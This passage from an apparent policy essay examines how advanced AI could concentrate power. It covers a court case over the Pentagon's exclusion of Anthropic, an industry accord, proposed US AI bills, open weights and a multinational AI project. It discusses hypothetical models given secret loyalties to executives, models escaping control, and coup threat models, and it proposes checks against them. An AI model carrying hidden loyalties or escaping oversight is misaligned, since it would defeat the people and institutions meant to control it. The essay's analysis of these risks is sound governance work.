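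The majority resolved unclear points of law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires before excluding a company, and that the court treated this as a harmless error. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which is critical of the ruling, warns that officials could now use the same power against other contractors they dislike.

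Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree, since it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

A company can evidently refuse a powerful government and survive. Anthropic claims the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might have given in. The refusal also didn't stop the Pentagon from looking for other suppliers. Having several suppliers protects a government against a disloyal company,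 but also makes it easier for the government to drop a company with scruples. Suppliers could prevent this only if they all insisted on the same limits, but each could win business by giving way.

The court's reasoning also shows that two of Forethought's aims conflict. The judges worried because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates. A chief executive who wanted to give the model a secret loyalty would use the same kind of access. A company that can make a model refuse a president's illegal order can also make it refuse a legal one, so a safeguard against presidents may increase the power of executives. Publishing the limits on what the model will do, and changing them only if both the company and a body outside the president's control agree, would reduce this danger. Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic would be likely to welcome this arrangement.

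### What the accord and the bills cover

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under this voluntary self-regulation accord, an independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the internal monitoring teams and outside auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and names no government-appointed auditor. In early December, the administration's Super Intelligence Force gave developers until the end of the month to hire their auditors.

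The accord mainly addresses accidents and misuse, including hacking and biological and chemical threats. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, its aim is that each company's technology "behaves as intended". But a model secretly loyal to a chief executive would behave as he intended. The board committee might still restrain him if its members were independent in practice and the auditors told them enough.

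Congress had several stronger proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Anthropic has privately circulated its own draft, which Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a more drastic bill.

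| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Most relevant to concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican | Government evaluators inside companies test models before internal use |
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | Developers need approval before releasing advanced models |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill | Companies disclose and audit the use of AI to build AI |
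| Anthropic's draft | Shared privately with members of Congress | Only a federal judge can halt a model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee in both chambers | Nobody may build superintelligence |

The SAFE AI Act's testing of internal models is especially useful against exclusive access, since a plotter would not need to release his best system. The same regulator could limit how quickly a developer's models improve and require human oversight of its research. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would allow the regulator to ban fully automated AI research, which could prevent one company from suddenly pulling ahead. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could halt models almost immediately.

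That power could be abused, because the commerce secretary serves the president, who could press for an order against a company that had refused to work for him. Anthropic's draft reduces this danger by requiring the Commerce Department to act through a federal judge in Washington. It also limits the department to acting against a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, so a chief executive's plan to seize power by other means would not qualify. Anthropic also has an interest in making its models hard to halt. A good law would probably combine wide inspection with narrow emergency powers that a court could review quickly.

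The proposals also differ on the role of state governments, which could act as a second check. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the SAFE AI Act as a minimum that states may exceed, whereas Anthropic's draft would override some state laws. If the federal government stopped enforcing its own rules, strong state laws would still let someone else sue.

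Banning superintelligence would remove the largest source of power that rivals could compete for, as long as the ban held and other countries observed a similar one. The bill would also pause the most advanced development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The ban would not prevent every kind of technological despotism, because AI well short of superintelligence might still be able to do the work of a police state's staff.

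All five proposals would need either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Trump has opposed binding AI regulation. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin puts the votes needed for an override at 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate. The Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate in the November elections, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

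### Legislatures, courts and the press

Congress can investigate without the president's consent. Democrats will lead its committees from January 2027, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming chairs have promised to examine subjects including AI companies, surveillance and the White House's ties to industry. An investigation can reveal a plan before it succeeds, but Congress would still depend on someone else to stop the plan.

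A scandal at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, shows both the effect of outside scrutiny and a president's influence over a private company. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after press reports about him. The board said it did not intend to bring him back, but it reinstated him within days, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. This suggests that a board committee might give way to a president too. But newspapers reported the pressure, and by early December Huang was answering questions in both chambers of Congress.

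Reporters and committees learned about Nvidia from officials, company insiders and government records. They would have more trouble investigating a chief executive who plotted only with his own AI, because the evidence would be on computers he controlled. Forethought recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as in the executive branch, so that the executive is not the only branch able to inspect such systems. The inspectors would also need a legal right to enter and a court willing to punish a company that destroyed its records.

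### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights is a more radical way to prevent exclusive access. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, and no government can recall every copy. Opposition parties, courts and foreign states could use it, and independent researchers could search it for hidden loyalties without the developer's permission.

Open weights do much less to equalise the number of copies that people can run. If a ruler can run a billion copies of a model and his opponents can run 10,000, he has 100,000 times as much labour. Publication also helps little if a developer keeps a much better model for itself, and any developer can stop publishing. Anyone who downloads a model may be able to remove its rules against causing harm, so openness increases the number of people who could cause a catastrophe. Openness is a safer protection where defences are strong, and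 much harder to justify for a model that could help a small group start a pandemic.

Competition between companies that keep their weights private is a less risky way to avoid a monopoly. In OpenAI's November 2026 post *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". They lead one of the competitors, so they have a commercial reason to favour this view, but Forethought also prefers several developers. Altman and Brockman also call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

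### A shared project and its votes

If one project came to govern the world, the rules for running it would matter greatly. Forethought's note on world government proposes a coalition of democratic countries, so that if one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. The author holds these views weakly and claims only that the prospect of a world government makes such a coalition more desirable.

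The first arrangement would last for a limited number of years, after which the members would have to renegotiate it. Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, began this way. Nobody yet knows how to design a good world government, and by renegotiating later the members could draw on more experience and on help from the AI itself. But a government in control of a superintelligence might refuse to renegotiate and use it to disarm any member that demanded new terms. Intelsat's members could not have used a satellite network that way.

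Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, with larger countries getting more. If every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If votes followed current population, a country could manufacture voters, since advanced AI might make it possible to create digital citizens or raise children very quickly. A country with 10 million of a coalition's 100 million people could gain a majority by multiplying its population by ten, which would give it 100 million of 190 million. Under fixed weights it would keep 10 per cent of the votes. The note acknowledges that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed for ordinary reasons.

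Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits from AGI and credible assurances that the project would not violate their sovereignty, so they would have less reason to sabotage it or race against it. The note defends leaving them out partly on the grounds that the United States would probably not accept global democracy. It also argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, whereas going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten.

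That argument is about the diversity of views in government. It does little to address the objection of someone in an excluded country, who would live under a power he could not vote against. The coalition would dominate him in Pettit's sense, even if its members were free and it sent him generous payments.

The most serious objection to any single project is that it creates the target it is meant to protect. A plotter who seized the only project would face no rivals, whereas four would remain if the plotter seized one of five similar developers. Forethought's own coup report advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, and to protect any central project against coups. The objection is much weaker if one developer would soon outpace the rest anyway, because there would then be a dominant developer to seize whether or not governments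 had planned for one. While several developers have similar capabilities, merging them would probably increase the danger.

The members of a multinational AI project would also need a physical way to enforce votes. If most of the computers were in one country, its government could send troops to the data centres after losing a vote. Its partners could refuse to supply chips or maintenance, but this would work only until the project could provide its own. It would be harder for one government to seize control if the computers were spread across several countries and the AI were designed to act only with approval from more than one of them. The members would have to agree on this before any of them was strong enough to refuse.

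### Who enforces the rules

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes on the way to seizing power. But it argues that a leader acting alone could not remove some of them, such as government oversight or terms of service built into the software. Others would be harder to abolish if people understood the reasons for them and they did not slow useful work. Forethought also argues that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity for a coup may never seriously consider one.

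The last reply is the most persuasive because it does not require anyone to defeat a determined despot. The first is weaker after the Anthropic case, because the Pentagon could drop Claude from its contracts and so did not need to remove Anthropic's limits on it.

Adding more safeguards helps only if different people control them. Suppose there are five, each with an even chance of stopping a plot. If they work independently, the chance that at least one stops it is about 97 per cent. If all five depend on officials whom the president can dismiss, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance could be as low as 50 per cent. Similarly, an internal team, an auditor and a board committee could amount to a single check if the chief executive chose all their members.

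Courts also depend on other people to carry out their orders, such as an order for a president to stop doing something. Those people have usually complied because they respected the law or feared the consequences of ignoring it. If machines did their work, the machines would have to obey the courts directly. Developers could build them to do so, with several judges holding separate digital keys, but a government would have to require this while it still had soldiers and officials who could refuse orders.

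Leaders have one selfish reason to accept such limits. A politician or chief executive who is unsure who will win the race for advanced AI should want the winner to be restrained, because the winner may well be someone else. This reason is strongest while the race is close and largely disappears once a leader becomes confident of winning.
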